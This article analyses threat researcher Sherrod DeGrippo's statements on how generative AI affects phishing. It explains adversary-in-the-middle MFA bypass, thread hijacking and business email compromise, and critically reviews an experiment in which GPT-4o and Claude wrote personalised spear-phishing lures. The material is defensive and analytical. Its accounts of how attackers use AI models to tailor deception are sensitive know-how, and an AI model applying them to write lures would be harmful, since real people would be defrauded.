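# Sherrod DeGrippo on AI in phishing and social engineering

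## Sherrod DeGrippo's work and how phishing operates

Sherrod DeGrippo specializes in threat intelligence, the study of who carries out cyberattacks and how. They lead that work at Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and earlier held senior posts at Microsoft and at Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses. Much of their public work concerns social engineering, getting into a system or stealing money by deceiving a person instead of breaking the technology. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get someone to reveal a password, send a payment or open a harmful file.

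Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, seems useful to professional scammers. A chatbot can write a fluent email in seconds, and a deepfake, which is AI-generated or AI-altered voice, image or video, can imitate a real person or depict an invented one. DeGrippo has often addressed how much this changes attacks aimed at people, and experiments, email data and reported cases can partly answer that question. The answer depends a good deal on how phishing works, because an attack has several stages and good writing helps with only some of them.

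### Career

The fullest account of DeGrippo's career comes from their spring 2026 interview on the FBI podcast *Ahead of the Threat*. It begins at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile, and continues through the security firms Secureworks, Symantec and Nexium to Proofpoint, where DeGrippo became vice president of threat research and detection. By October 2023 they were director of threat intelligence strategy at Microsoft, the title N2K Cyber (2023) used when it announced them as host of the new Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. They still introduced themselves that way in a June 2025 episode (Microsoft, 2025). By the time of the FBI interview they were general manager of global threat intelligence, although the interviewer, Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division, gave their title as deputy chief information security officer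 and general manager for customer security. DeGrippo signed off as host in Microsoft's *A Farewell from Sherrod* (2026), released on July 29, and Joseph (2026) reported their move to Palo Alto Networks in *Sherrod DeGrippo*, a notice in the August issue of Cyber Magazine.

All three companies sell protection against the attacks DeGrippo describes. DeGrippo told Leatherman, half joking, that nobody should listen to a talk about threats without "demanding to know where the data is coming from first". Microsoft's data is telemetry, which is data that security products automatically record about the attacks they detect. DeGrippo said it covers about 1.5 billion devices, plus email, cloud services, browsers and search.

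Two figures from this field seem to contradict each other, but both can be true. Chain Store Age's *Study* (2019) reported Proofpoint's finding that more than 99% of the threats it observed needed a person to act, such as by opening a file or following a link. Leatherman, introducing DeGrippo, said 97% of identity attacks were bulk password guessing, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. Proofpoint mostly monitors email, where an attack usually needs the reader to act, while Microsoft also monitors logins, where a machine can guess passwords continuously. Both figures count attempts, so neither shows which kind of attack succeeds more often.

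### Why attackers go after people

At Proofpoint, DeGrippo explained why attackers target people in roughly economic terms. In a statement that Information Security Buzz printed on June 22, 2022, they argued that organizations had focused on defending buildings, networks and cloud systems, which had left human beings "the most relied upon entry point for compromise". Proofpoint's *2022 Social Engineering Report* (2022) contains nearly the same sentence, with "most reliable" for "most relied upon", so it is probably safest to read the statement as the company's view with DeGrippo's name on it. The company's summary, *How Threat Actors Hijack Attention* (2022), adds the prediction that attackers will keep exploiting people for as long as a person is the "path of least resistance" to money.

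An earlier interview, Metro Philadelphia's *Cybercriminals capitalizing on COVID-19 panic*, sounds more like DeGrippo's own voice. In the first weeks of the pandemic, they described five weeks of virus-themed email campaigns, sent in waves of a dozen to 200,000 messages. They said the emails looked realistic and played on psychology, and that attackers often used Google and LinkedIn to target victims. DeGrippo advised readers to watch for spelling and grammatical errors, and to confirm by voice any urgent request from a boss to wire money to a new account. Chatbots make the advice about spelling almost useless because they can write without such errors. Confirming by phone still works however well the email is written, although a cloned voice could defeat it.

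### The stages of a phishing attack

An example attack on a university employee can be built from two real campaigns. In late 2021 Proofpoint saw a rise in COVID-themed emails that tried to steal logins, mostly at North American universities. In November 2025 Microsoft devoted part of a podcast episode to the Payroll Pirates, criminals who used phishing to redirect the wages of university staff. Choosing a target and writing the message mostly involve working with information and language. Delivering the message, hosting the fake login page and capturing the login depend on infrastructure such as servers, web addresses and hijacked accounts. Turning the stolen access into money involves both language and infrastructure.

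A threat actor, meaning a person or group that carries out attacks, whether criminal or working for a state, first decides whom to target and whom to impersonate. Proofpoint's *Why All Threats Are Not Created Equal*, a summary of an interview with DeGrippo, says attackers keep asking whose system to get into, whose name to send from, and whom to become next. At a university, they can find much of this information on public staff pages. An attacker sending 200,000 identical emails can skip the research and work from a list of addresses. More precise attacks take more research, and until recently a person had to do it.

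The lure comes next. It is the text, image or story that persuades the recipient to act. For the university it was news about COVID testing or the Omicron variant, which every employee had some reason to open at the time. Proofpoint says the lure is meant to make the reader feel that something is urgent, or that someone can be trusted or can help. Attackers take their subjects from the news and the calendar. In 2021 the company's researchers saw lures about tax refunds, Valentine's Day lingerie and early access to a new season of *Squid Game*. Proofpoint counted an average of more than six million COVID-related threats a day that year but still judged that the theme was becoming less effective, probably because people had learned to recognize it. Attackers therefore keep trying new subjects and reuse the ones that get clicks.

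A lure can also be a whole conversation. A criminal group that Proofpoint tracks as TA576 emailed accounting and finance organizations as "John Stevens", who wanted help preparing a tax return. The first email was harmless, and only people who replied received the link to the malicious document. Groups aligned with Iran and North Korea used the same method on targets of political interest. This takes the attacker time, because someone has to write plausible replies.

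To decide whether to deliver a message, a mail filter checks far more than the prose, including which server sent it, whether the sender normally writes to the recipient, and where the links go. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of an internet domain tell other mail systems to reject messages that falsely carry the domain's name. An attacker can get around DMARC by registering a lookalike address or taking over an account that the recipient already trusts.

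With a stolen mailbox, an attacker can reply inside an existing conversation, a technique known as thread hijacking. Proofpoint counted more than 500 campaigns that used it in 2021, involving 16 families of malware. In most of them, malware copied conversations off infected computers and the attacker's system replied automatically, generally with text unrelated to the discussion. Fraudsters who worked by hand were more convincing because they answered specific points in the thread, but they could not work at anywhere near the same scale. A tool that could write a fitting reply to each stolen thread would make convincing replies possible at the scale of the automated campaigns. This is one of the few steps in an attack where better writing and existing infrastructure make each other more effective.

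The university email links to a copy of the university's login page. Attackers often host such pages, or malware, on services people already use, like OneDrive or Google Drive. Nearly 1,000 of the campaigns Proofpoint tracked in 2021 used such services, about 14% of the total. Google addresses were the most common among the malicious links, but Microsoft addresses drew more than twice as many clicks, so the number of links attackers send is a poor guide to which ones people click. Phishing experiments usually report the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. This rate is useful, but it doesn't measure how many people give up their passwords, because after the click the recipient still has to type one in, and the page has to be online and unblocked when they do.

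Some phishing emails give a phone number instead of a link. The recipient sees a bill for something they never bought, calls to complain, and reaches the attacker. Proofpoint was seeing more than 250,000 such emails a day, and knew of one victim who lost almost $50,000 to an attacker posing as a representative of the antivirus brand Norton LifeLock.

### Adversary-in-the-middle phishing

A copied login page captures the victim's password. For years the standard defense was multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. DeGrippo recommended MFA to Metro Philadelphia's readers.

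Adversary-in-the-middle phishing gets around this by relaying a real login through the attacker's server. The employee types a password into the false page, and the server passes it to the university's real login page. When the real page prompts for the second proof, the false page shows the employee the same prompt, and the server relays the answer. The real service then issues a session token, a piece of data that the browser presents so that the user need not log in at every click. The token travels back through the attacker's server, which keeps a copy. Whoever holds the copy is logged in as the employee until the token expires or an administrator cancels it.

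Security MEA's *Threat Actors Scale And Commoditize Uncommon Tools And Techniques*, an article on Proofpoint's annual report, lists the spread of MFA bypass among the main developments of 2022. Criminals no longer have to build the relay, since they can rent one from services such as Tycoon2FA, which Microsoft later disrupted. The attack takes no skill with words, because the false page shows the victim what the real one would and software does the rest. Reading the email carefully doesn't help a person who has already reached the page. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware security key, protects better because it checks the web address and won't give a false site a valid response. Microsoft's researchers recommended it in the episode on the payroll thefts.

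Once they had the session, the Payroll Pirates changed the employee's direct deposit so that wages went to an account they controlled. Other attackers use the same access differently. Spies copy the mailbox, and criminal groups may install malware that leads to a ransom demand. Many attackers repeat the process by using the account to phish the victim's colleagues, who trust the sender.

### Business email compromise

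Business email compromise is a type of phishing that can do without most of this machinery. The attacker poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to redirect a payment or obtain data, often starting with a harmless-sounding question to see who answers. Proofpoint was blocking about 80,000 emails a month that opened by asking the recipient to do a small task. The attacker then asks people who reply to buy gift cards for the boss, change a payroll account, or pay an invoice with new bank details.

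Such an email may contain no link, attachment or fake web page, so a filter can check little besides the sender and the wording. The victim makes the payment through the normal system. The fraud depends on whether the request sounds like the person it claims to come from and gets details right, such as who pays whom and when. If generative AI makes a large difference anywhere in phishing, this is a natural place to look for it.

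### Proofpoint's early view of ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Proofpoint considered how it would affect phishing and expected little change. In *Chatbot Phishing Emails*, Starr, who ran the machine learning teams for the company's security products, wrote that attackers might use the chatbot "to improve grammar or randomize attacks" (vary the wording so that no two messages match), but did not expect it to improve highly targeted phishing. Proofpoint explained its reasoning at more length in *How Proofpoint Aegis Uses Machine Learning*, which Starr wrote with Luis Blando, the head of the same product group. DeGrippo wrote neither post, and the position is the company's.

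Part of the argument was that ChatGPT produced text but not the infrastructure an attack also needs. It could not send mail from an impersonated system, and Proofpoint's filters would still check senders, links and attachments no matter who wrote the message. Proofpoint sells these filters and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is sound as far as it goes, because even a perfect imitation of a chief executive has to be sent from some address.

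Blando and Starr granted that correct business English might make a message more credible and win some extra clicks. But they also argued that the models lacked information about how a particular boss or vendor writes and what would persuade a particular recipient, and had no training on current events that could be used for a timely lure. The post included a generated email that, according to its caption, did not read like Proofpoint's own chief executive.

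This described a chatbot working from a one-line request fairly well, but it was less accurate about what an attacker could do with one. Proofpoint's own researchers had just documented hundreds of campaigns that used stolen email threads, which show exactly how someone's colleagues write. An attacker could paste such a thread into the chatbot, along with the morning's headlines. Later models can also search for such material themselves. *Social engineering*, a later volume of Proofpoint's Human Factor series, describes attacks on people as "easier to personalize than ever".

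## What DeGrippo says AI changes for attackers

Proofpoint's product team asked what ChatGPT could and couldn't write, while DeGrippo, by then at Microsoft, mostly asked how much effort an attacker would bother to make. In 2026 DeGrippo gave two answers that sound rather different. In January they compared AI to a somewhat better spell check, and nine weeks later, in April, they wrote that it was "upgrading" attacks.

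DeGrippo plays down what attackers do with AI but is not skeptical of the technology itself. In *Beyond AI for Security Hype* (2025), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, they said they used ChatGPT "literally all day long" and compared AI to the moon landings.

### The spell-check comparison

DeGrippo made the comparison on January 28 in *Fact vs Hype* (2026), another episode of the podcast, with two Microsoft colleagues, security researcher Crane Hassold and Chloé Messdaghi, who works on AI governance. DeGrippo pointed out that attackers have had autocorrect, spell check and grammar check for years. Now they can also run a message through an AI check, which DeGrippo called "a tool that's gotten a little bit better". It makes the attacker's existing work faster or easier.

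This describes some fraudsters, such as one who writes in a second language and already has a story, a victim and a mailbox to send from. But a spell checker needs a draft to correct, and it can't reply to a stolen email thread or turn one lure into separate versions for a payroll clerk and a professor. DeGrippo didn't think polishing text was AI's only use. When Hassold said that researching targets before an attack was a more realistic use, DeGrippo replied, "You'd be a fool not to."

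DeGrippo's main argument that day was that most threat actors, including many sophisticated ones, have the psychology of people who stop once they have what they came for. Few go on to break into other systems after getting the data or the money. DeGrippo expected the same attitude toward AI. If an email is passable and earns enough for the time spent on it, the attacker will decide that it is "good enough for my purposes". DeGrippo doubted that attackers would push the technology "to the edge of the possible", except for a few "apex predator" groups, which are rarer and more dangerous. DeGrippo offered this as a judgment, without data, and invited the guests to disagree.

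Messdaghi agreed that most attackers want to get money quickly and leave. Hassold brought up the Nigerian prince email, which has circulated for about 30 years and still makes money, sometimes with nearly the same text as in 2005. Hassold estimated that 90% to 95% of threat actors want money, and said they want the most money for the least work, so AI "doesn't really do much for them". Hassold thought state-backed groups would invest more in AI because they will spend whatever a mission takes and can afford to build their own tools.

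DeGrippo also wondered whether bosses at ransomware gangs, some of which hold stand-up meetings and use ticketing systems like any startup, tell their staff to use AI, and jokingly asked the gangs to release more chat logs. Security companies see the attacks but rarely see attackers discussing how they work, and a theory of attacker psychology needs evidence from those discussions.

### AI as an upgrade

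DeGrippo's second statement is a blog post, *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface*, which Microsoft published on April 2, 2026. DeGrippo wrote it around the time of the RSAC Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry. "AI is not just accelerating cyberattacks, it's upgrading them," DeGrippo writes. Attackers now use AI to plan, refine and sustain their operations, and DeGrippo argues that this matters more than speed, the word people had used for a year to sum up AI and cybersecurity.

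DeGrippo's main example is phishing. According to the post, email is still the fastest and cheapest way in, and AI has improved the message that gets someone to click. It helps attackers localize a lure and adapt it to the recipient's role. A convincing Italian email, for instance, needs the idioms and institutions an Italian reader expects as well as a good translation. Attackers might send an overdue invoice to someone in accounts and a job application to someone in recruitment. DeGrippo cites Microsoft's click-through rates of 54% for phishing that uses AI and roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. DeGrippo also warns that better lures are more dangerous when attackers pair them with MFA-bypass services such as Tycoon2FA.

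According to the post, attackers still want passwords, money and secrets, and a person usually remains in charge. DeGrippo says fully autonomous AI does not typically run these campaigns.

DeGrippo then goes through six stages of an attack and lists what AI does in each. Four of them involve deceiving people:

- **Reconnaissance.** AI speeds up research into the target's systems and the invention of personas, the false characters an attacker will play. Less time passes between choosing a target and first contacting it.
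- **Resource development.** Here the attacker prepares materials. AI produces forged documents and polished cover stories, and supports infrastructure at scale. A forged document gives a persona something to show when a cautious victim asks for proof.
- **Initial access.** The attacker approaches the victim with altered voices, deepfakes, or messages customized with data scraped from the web. DeGrippo writes that people find such lures increasingly hard to tell from genuine messages.
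- **Persistence and evasion.** The attacker tries to stay inside without anyone noticing. AI multiplies fake identities and automates routine communication, so that the intruder looks like part of normal business.

The remaining two stages are mostly technical. In weaponization, AI helps write and debug malware. In post-compromise operations, it adapts the attacker's tools to the victim's systems, but DeGrippo says it sometimes also negotiates the ransom, which requires persuasion.

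DeGrippo presented this list at the conference as a way for defenders to set priorities, and it works better for that than as evidence. It has no counts or cases for the individual stages, so a reader can't tell whether forged documents turn up in one attack in ten or one in ten thousand, or how often attacks succeed because of them. The post measures AI's effect only on clicks.

### Do the two statements conflict?

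DeGrippo's January and April statements mostly don't conflict, because the first is about how hard attackers will try and the second is about how good the resulting attacks are. An attacker who makes no more effort than before will still produce better work with a better tool. In both statements, attackers keep their old goals and use AI to make existing work easier.

They do disagree about how much AI helps attackers. "A little bit better" is hard to reconcile with more than four times as many clicks, if that figure holds for real attacks. The April post also describes a much bigger change than spell check would make. It says that the barrier to sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", so that one motivated person can now do what once took a state or an organized gang.

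DeGrippo already knew the click figure in January, so it doesn't explain the change in tone. Messdaghi had quoted the same two percentages to DeGrippo in October 2025, and mentioned the 4.5-fold difference in January shortly after DeGrippo made the spell-check comparison. But DeGrippo heard something new in March, when they interviewed two Microsoft analysts who described a North Korean group using AI in every step of its work. The occasions also differed. DeGrippo introduced the January conversation as a "Hot Takes" episode and began by asking the guests to get rid of the hype, whereas the April post appeared on the blog of a company that sells security products and ended with a link to them. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered.

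### Testing the "good enough" argument

DeGrippo's argument from psychology can be restated in economic terms. Better wording brings in more victims, but it takes time. An attacker who wants money will keep improving a lure until the next hour of work would cost more than it earns. If a lure of quality *q* brings in revenue *R(q)* and costs *C(q)* to make, that point is where *R′(q) = C′(q)*. AI lowers the cost of each improvement, so an equally ambitious attacker stops at a higher *q*.

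On this reading, the argument implies that attackers will have little interest in perfect lures but will use AI very widely for adequate ones, which is close to what DeGrippo wrote in April. It also means Hassold's conclusion doesn't follow from Hassold's premise, because people who want the most money for the least work should be eager to use a tool that removes work. The Nigerian prince email is a special case, because its senders already have a template they can reuse with almost no effort. A fraudster who writes individual replies to accounts departments has much more to gain from AI.

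DeGrippo's account of why people fall for scams also suggests that lures needn't be perfect. In the November 2025 episode, DeGrippo named urgency, habit and emotion as the three levers, and didn't include flawless prose. A message can set a deadline, use a brand or a boss's name that the reader responds to automatically, and provoke a strong feeling. Someone moved in all three ways will do things they normally wouldn't.

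Zack Korman, the guest in that episode, had data consistent with this. Korman is chief technology officer of Pistachio, a company that sends simulated phishing emails to its customers' employees. In the first six months, Korman said, 35% to 40% of the people in a typical organization do at least one thing they shouldn't, such as clicking or replying. IT staff do about average, which suggests that knowing about phishing offers little protection. Korman attributed this to timing, saying that a fake friend request from someone you met that day can work even if parts of it look odd. Korman sells these simulations and has an interest in showing that people need them, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, AI may help attackers more by finding a story that suits a particular person on a particular day than by correcting their grammar.

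In *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), the podcast's March 11 episode, DeGrippo said that some mistakes make a reader think of phishing, while others just seem like the way a person talks. They imagined an attacker asking for colloquial, localized French or Italian with the grammar and spelling made 20% less perfect. A good lure therefore sounds like its supposed sender, even if that means including mistakes. Greg Schlomer, one of the two analysts on the episode, suggested that an attacker could have AI imitate a public figure's style from blog posts and from emails the victim had already received, which DeGrippo called "easy." Proofpoint's team had earlier said not to expect much from the chatbot, partly because it lacked information about how a particular boss writes.

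The argument is less reliable for predicting who will use AI most. DeGrippo and Hassold had both expected it to be the elite groups, but Schlomer reported that the earliest adopters among North Korean groups were Jasper Sleet, a job-fraud operation with thousands of loosely organized workers, and Storm-1877, which goes after money wherever it finds an opening. Schlomer said that more elite groups, such as Citrine Sleet and Jade Sleet, are bureaucratic and probably have less freedom to experiment. The other analyst, whom the podcast names only as Vlad H., wondered whether veteran malware authors might resist AI out of pride in their craft, as some programmers do. These accounts support the idea that attackers take the easy path, but not the exception DeGrippo made for the top groups. Still, the earliest adopters may not use AI best, and the elite groups may catch up. In October 2026, after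 DeGrippo had left the company, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) still found "varying levels of adoption" among North Korean groups that were expanding their use of AI.

Storm-1877 also complicates the argument because it doesn't seem to stop experimenting when something works. According to Vlad H., the group tries a new kind of attack on real targets, drops it if it fails and expands it if it succeeds, and it had sped up sharply in the preceding six months. The typical attacker DeGrippo describes sticks with what works. That makes sense when experiments take a lot of effort, but once they take almost none, even a lazy attacker has a reason to keep trying things.

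How good an attack has to be also depends on the defense. DeGrippo described security to Korman as a volley in which each side responds to the other's last move. An email that got past filters and readers last year may not work now, so even attackers who want to do the minimum will have to improve.

### Hassold's objection about AI-written email

In the January episode, Hassold distinguished between how attackers could use AI and how they demonstrably do. Hassold doubted that anyone knows how much phishing AI writes, and said it is very hard to measure across large volumes of mail. Well-written phishing is decades older than ChatGPT, so a good email doesn't show that AI wrote it, though people assume that criminals use chatbots to write sophisticated emails and vary the wording.

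The objection is strong, and it also applies to DeGrippo's April post. To say that AI is improving real phishing campaigns, an analyst has to know which ones used it. Sometimes there is direct evidence, such as when an AI company catches attackers using its service. But it is rarely possible to tell from an email's text alone whether attackers used AI, and this will get harder as AI writing becomes more natural.

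Hassold also argued that it may not matter who or what wrote the email, because AI changes only the body of a message and filters check much else. Proofpoint had made the same argument about ChatGPT. The published transcript attributes this passage to DeGrippo, almost certainly by mistake. It begins "Yeah, I agree with that", straight after DeGrippo's own remark about spell check, and ends with the speaker joking about their stream of consciousness and handing over to Messdaghi, as a guest might. Hassold had also made the same case three months earlier. Anyone who trusted the transcript's label would think DeGrippo had dismissed the effect of AI on phishing just before writing that it was an upgrade.

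The earlier version came in the podcast's October 22 episode, *The New Frontlines of Cybersecurity* (2025). When DeGrippo cited a finding that AI-driven phishing was three times as effective as traditional phishing, Hassold interrupted, "If it reaches its target, it is more effective." He said AI doesn't affect much of what Microsoft's filters check, and compared a blocked phishing email to a tree that falls in the forest with nobody to hear it.

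This is right about blocked emails, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If the same number of messages arrive but AI triples the share of people who fall for them, there are roughly three times as many victims. Filters also have fewer signs of fraud to detect in business email compromise and in mail from hijacked accounts. And they only protect the channels they cover. Hassold said in the same October episode that attackers now move almost immediately from email to text messages, Teams or WhatsApp, where detection is less developed.

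In January, Messdaghi replied to Hassold that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on an AI phishing email, partly because the misspellings are gone. Messdaghi concluded that the old advice about being careful before clicking still applies, and accepted that analysts can make a good guess that attackers used AI but often have no solid proof. The reply shows that AI can make a lure more effective, but it doesn't answer Hassold's question about how many real attackers are using it that way.

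### From acceleration to "piece by piece"

In the October 2025 episode, DeGrippo said that the A in AI might as well stand for "acceleration". Attackers were using AI much as office workers do, to research, tidy things up and get started on code. DeGrippo gave the example of searching stolen data. A few years earlier, searching eight terabytes of it had been a miserable job for several people, but now an attacker could ask a language model what it contained. Old breaches had therefore become more dangerous. The same searches could also supply the names, invoices and past conversations that make a lure convincing, though DeGrippo didn't say so. DeGrippo also expected the advantage of AI phishing to grow.

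The January statement looks like a temporary dip in DeGrippo's estimate of AI's effect. In October, DeGrippo expected the effect to grow. They played it down in January, then in April described it as larger than before and different in kind, since the April post says that speed is no longer the main thing. Their view of the attackers' aims and basic methods hardly changed. When Brett Leatherman introduced DeGrippo on the FBI podcast that spring, he said their teams kept finding that the attacks that succeed at scale "aren't necessarily novel".

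DeGrippo's expectations about AI autonomy have changed more clearly. In March 2026, DeGrippo said AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, were doing attackers' "janitorial-type work", and in April still saw a person in charge of most campaigns. After moving to Unit 42, DeGrippo told CyberScoop that AI had "seeped into every part of what threat actors do". Attackers were still using it "piece by piece by piece", DeGrippo said, but attacks in which AI agents handle all the parts at once would come soon.

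CyberScoop's example was an attack on a Unit 42 customer. The intruder used an agentic framework, software that lets AI carry out a sequence of tasks, to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken an estimated ten days or more. This is the kind of acceleration DeGrippo described in 2025. The weaknesses CyberScoop mentions were in the company's systems, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI can run a deception from start to finish. Unit 42 has described AI as a "force multiplier" that makes attacks faster and more efficient without significantly changing how attackers get in.

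## Click experiments and email data on AI-written phishing

DeGrippo's strongest evidence that AI is making phishing more effective is a pair of click-through rates. In the April post on Microsoft's blog, they write that "we are seeing" rates of 54% when attackers use AI, compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. The numbers almost certainly come from an experiment in which researchers emailed 101 volunteers, though most readers would take the post to mean that Microsoft had measured real attacks.

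### Where the 54% figure comes from

The same percentages appear in Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which gives no source for them. Two sentences later, the report says AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, citing a paper by "Harvard Kennedy School et al." That paper is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024). (Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person.) The paper's abstract contains both click rates and the profit estimate, so Microsoft very likely took the click rates from it too.

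The 2025 report said only that AI-automated emails "achieved" 54%, which is true of the experiment. DeGrippo's post presented this as something Microsoft was seeing in attackers' operations. Others have made similar mistakes. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quoted the rates and then said that most of the report's data came from Microsoft's 2025 fiscal year. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of AI-written phishing, lists the rates as an industry finding about "AI-enabled phishing operations", although they come from a university experiment.

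DeGrippo also mistakenly calls the difference a 450% increase. The 54% click rate is 4.5 times the 12% rate, which is an increase of 350%, the figure Heiding and colleagues give.

### How the experiment worked

Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers said they would use this information to send targeted marketing emails, and didn't mention phishing until afterwards. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The click counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

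| Group | Email | Click-through rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One nearly generic email | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Human expert | One email for the whole group, about research jobs | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| AI | A different email for each person | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| AI with human checks | The same, with corrections where needed | 56% | 14 of 25 |

The researchers adapted the control email from spam in their own inboxes. Email programs kept blocking it, so they made it less suspicious until it got through. The final version mentioned a research seminar. The expert email invited students from any field to apply as research assistants before a deadline. For the AI groups, a program built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and wrote a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. An example addressed to one of the researchers praised their recent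 paper and proposed a collaboration. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

The famous comparison is therefore between a nearly generic email and one written for a single reader. The emails differed both in who wrote them and in how much the writer knew about the recipient, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing AI with the human experts is a fairer test of its writing, and AI did no better than they did. The experts used one email for everybody, knowing little more than that the recipients studied or worked at universities.

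This suggests that relevance mattered most. When the researchers asked participants why they had trusted the email, about 40% of respondents in each AI group mentioned personalization, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. AI and expert emails did equally well on presentation, which included spelling and grammar. The expert email may just have suited its audience, since many people at a university would like a research job. Heiding and colleagues expected a single email to do worse with a larger and more varied group.

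AI's clearer advantage was its lower cost. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, each email took them about 23 minutes to research and another 10 to write. The automated version cost about four cents. DeGrippo attributes the higher click rate to "improved precision", which fits the experiment well. Experts could already write precise lures, but AI made it cheap to write a separate one for every target. Studies in 2023 found that AI still needed human help to match experts. The models in this experiment are now old too, so today's would probably do at least as well.

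### How far the result can be trusted

The 4.5-fold difference is very uncertain because the control group had only three clicks. A fourth click in that group would have cut the ratio to 3.5. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14. The experiment is good evidence that the tailored emails did better than the generic one, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how much better.

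The 12% is ordinary. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of AI email assistants, cites earlier simulations in which people fell for roughly 9% to 20% of phishing emails. The 54% is unusually high, and the setting probably contributed. The volunteers had just described their field of work and were expecting emails based on it, so a message about research in that field would have seemed less strange to them than to an employee who wasn't expecting one. On the other hand, some volunteers may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the rate. Only 60 of the 101 claimed their gift or clicked a link.

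The experiment also didn't measure how many people would have given up a password, because the link led to a survey. It mostly didn't test filters either, since the researchers took care to get their emails delivered. Hassold's objection that an email has to reach its target therefore still applies. But if all the generic emails arrived, AI emails with a 54% click rate would still produce more clicks than the generic ones unless filters stopped about 78% of the AI emails.

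Filters might catch AI-written phishing. Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails, many of them AI-written, and it flagged about 97%. It did worst on everyday phishing, catching 81%, and caught all nine of the experts' emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to tell how it would perform in a real mail system. Microsoft (2026) says in its *Digital Defense Report* that it screens 5.2 billion emails a day. If a filter wrongly blocked one in a thousand of those, it would stop more than five million legitimate emails a day.

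### The estimate of 50 times more profit

The profit figure comes from a model, with few observations of actual crime behind it. Heiding and colleagues estimated what an attacker would earn per hour, which comes to

*(mpq − C)/t − w*

Here *m* is the money from one successful attack, *p* the chance of a click, and *q* the chance that a click leads to any money. *C* is the cost of sending the email, *t* the hours it takes to prepare, and *w* the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere. The click rates come from the experiment, and the $136 for *m* comes from an industry estimate. The researchers found no credible crime data for *q*, so they used marketing data on the share of clicks that lead to a sale. Their low, middle and high values were 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%.

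At the middle value, an AI email brings in 136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72. An attacker who sends one a minute makes about $95 an hour after subtracting costs and an average Russian wage. A human expert's email brings in a cent more, but each one takes half an hour in the model, so the expert loses about $2 an hour.

Human experts make a profit in only one of the model's six scenarios, which combines the Russian wage with the highest *q*. They earn $6.10 an hour in that scenario, while AI earns $338.60, about 55 times as much. This is presumably the source of "up to 50 times". AI's emails are no more persuasive than the experts' in this scenario, and nearly all of the gain comes from sending 60 an hour instead of two.

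That makes the half-hour important, and it seems too long. In the experiment, one expert email served the whole group, yet the model counts the half-hour again for every recipient. Spread over 24 people, it is little more than a minute each, and most of AI's advantage disappears. The half-hour is reasonable only if each target needs a separate email. The researchers also note that they left out the work of turning a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. Building the tool costs an estimated $16,120. At the Russian wage, an attacker would have to target between about 2,900 and 54,000 people to recover that, depending on *q*.

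The direction of the result is still believable. If tailored emails take almost no time to write, attackers can send them to people who were never worth half an hour of work. But 50 is not a reliable estimate of what criminals actually gain.

### Later experiments

More recent studies have often asked people what they think of an email instead of tricking them into clicking. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did so because sending tailored attacks to real targets raises serious ethical problems. One group of participants saw three AI-written emails, and another saw three real spear-phishing emails from a collection run by APWG, an industry group that gathers phishing reports. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. The study tested whether participants found the AI-written emails less suspicious than the real spear-phishing emails.

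Real spear-phishing emails are a better baseline than a generic control because both sides of the comparison are targeted attacks. The claim that personalization works comes from earlier research, and this study wasn't designed to test it. The study's ratings can't be converted into click rates, and people rating emails probably read more carefully than people clearing an inbox.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) addressed the other weakness of the 2024 experiment, which was that writer and personalization changed together. Every message in its survey was AI-written, and the messages used four levels of workplace information, each adding to the last. Participants judged how convincing a message was and chose what they would do with it. The paper warns that choosing to open a link in a survey is not the same as clicking one. It also describes earlier findings on how persuasive AI-written phishing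 is as mixed, which the 54% figure alone does not show.

### Microsoft's email counts

Telemetry records what real attackers send, so it avoids the problem of an artificial setting. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026. The number fell to 7.6 billion in the second, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). The table gives monthly figures for all email phishing and for three types of attack. In QR code phishing, the victim uses a phone to scan a square barcode that contains the link. In CAPTCHA-gated phishing, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human keeps security scanners away from the fake login page.

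| Attacks detected | March 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All email phishing | 2.6 billion | 2.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| QR code phishing | 18.7 million | 17.4 million | 8.3 million |
| CAPTCHA-gated phishing | 11.9 million | 8.2 million | 2.2 million |
| Business email compromise | About 4 million | Nearly 9 million | 3.9 million |

The total declined slightly while individual techniques rose and fell quickly. A few large campaigns can cause such swings, and Microsoft thinks this is why business email compromise jumped in April. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for July to September describes a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of that quarter, so the overall decline didn't last.

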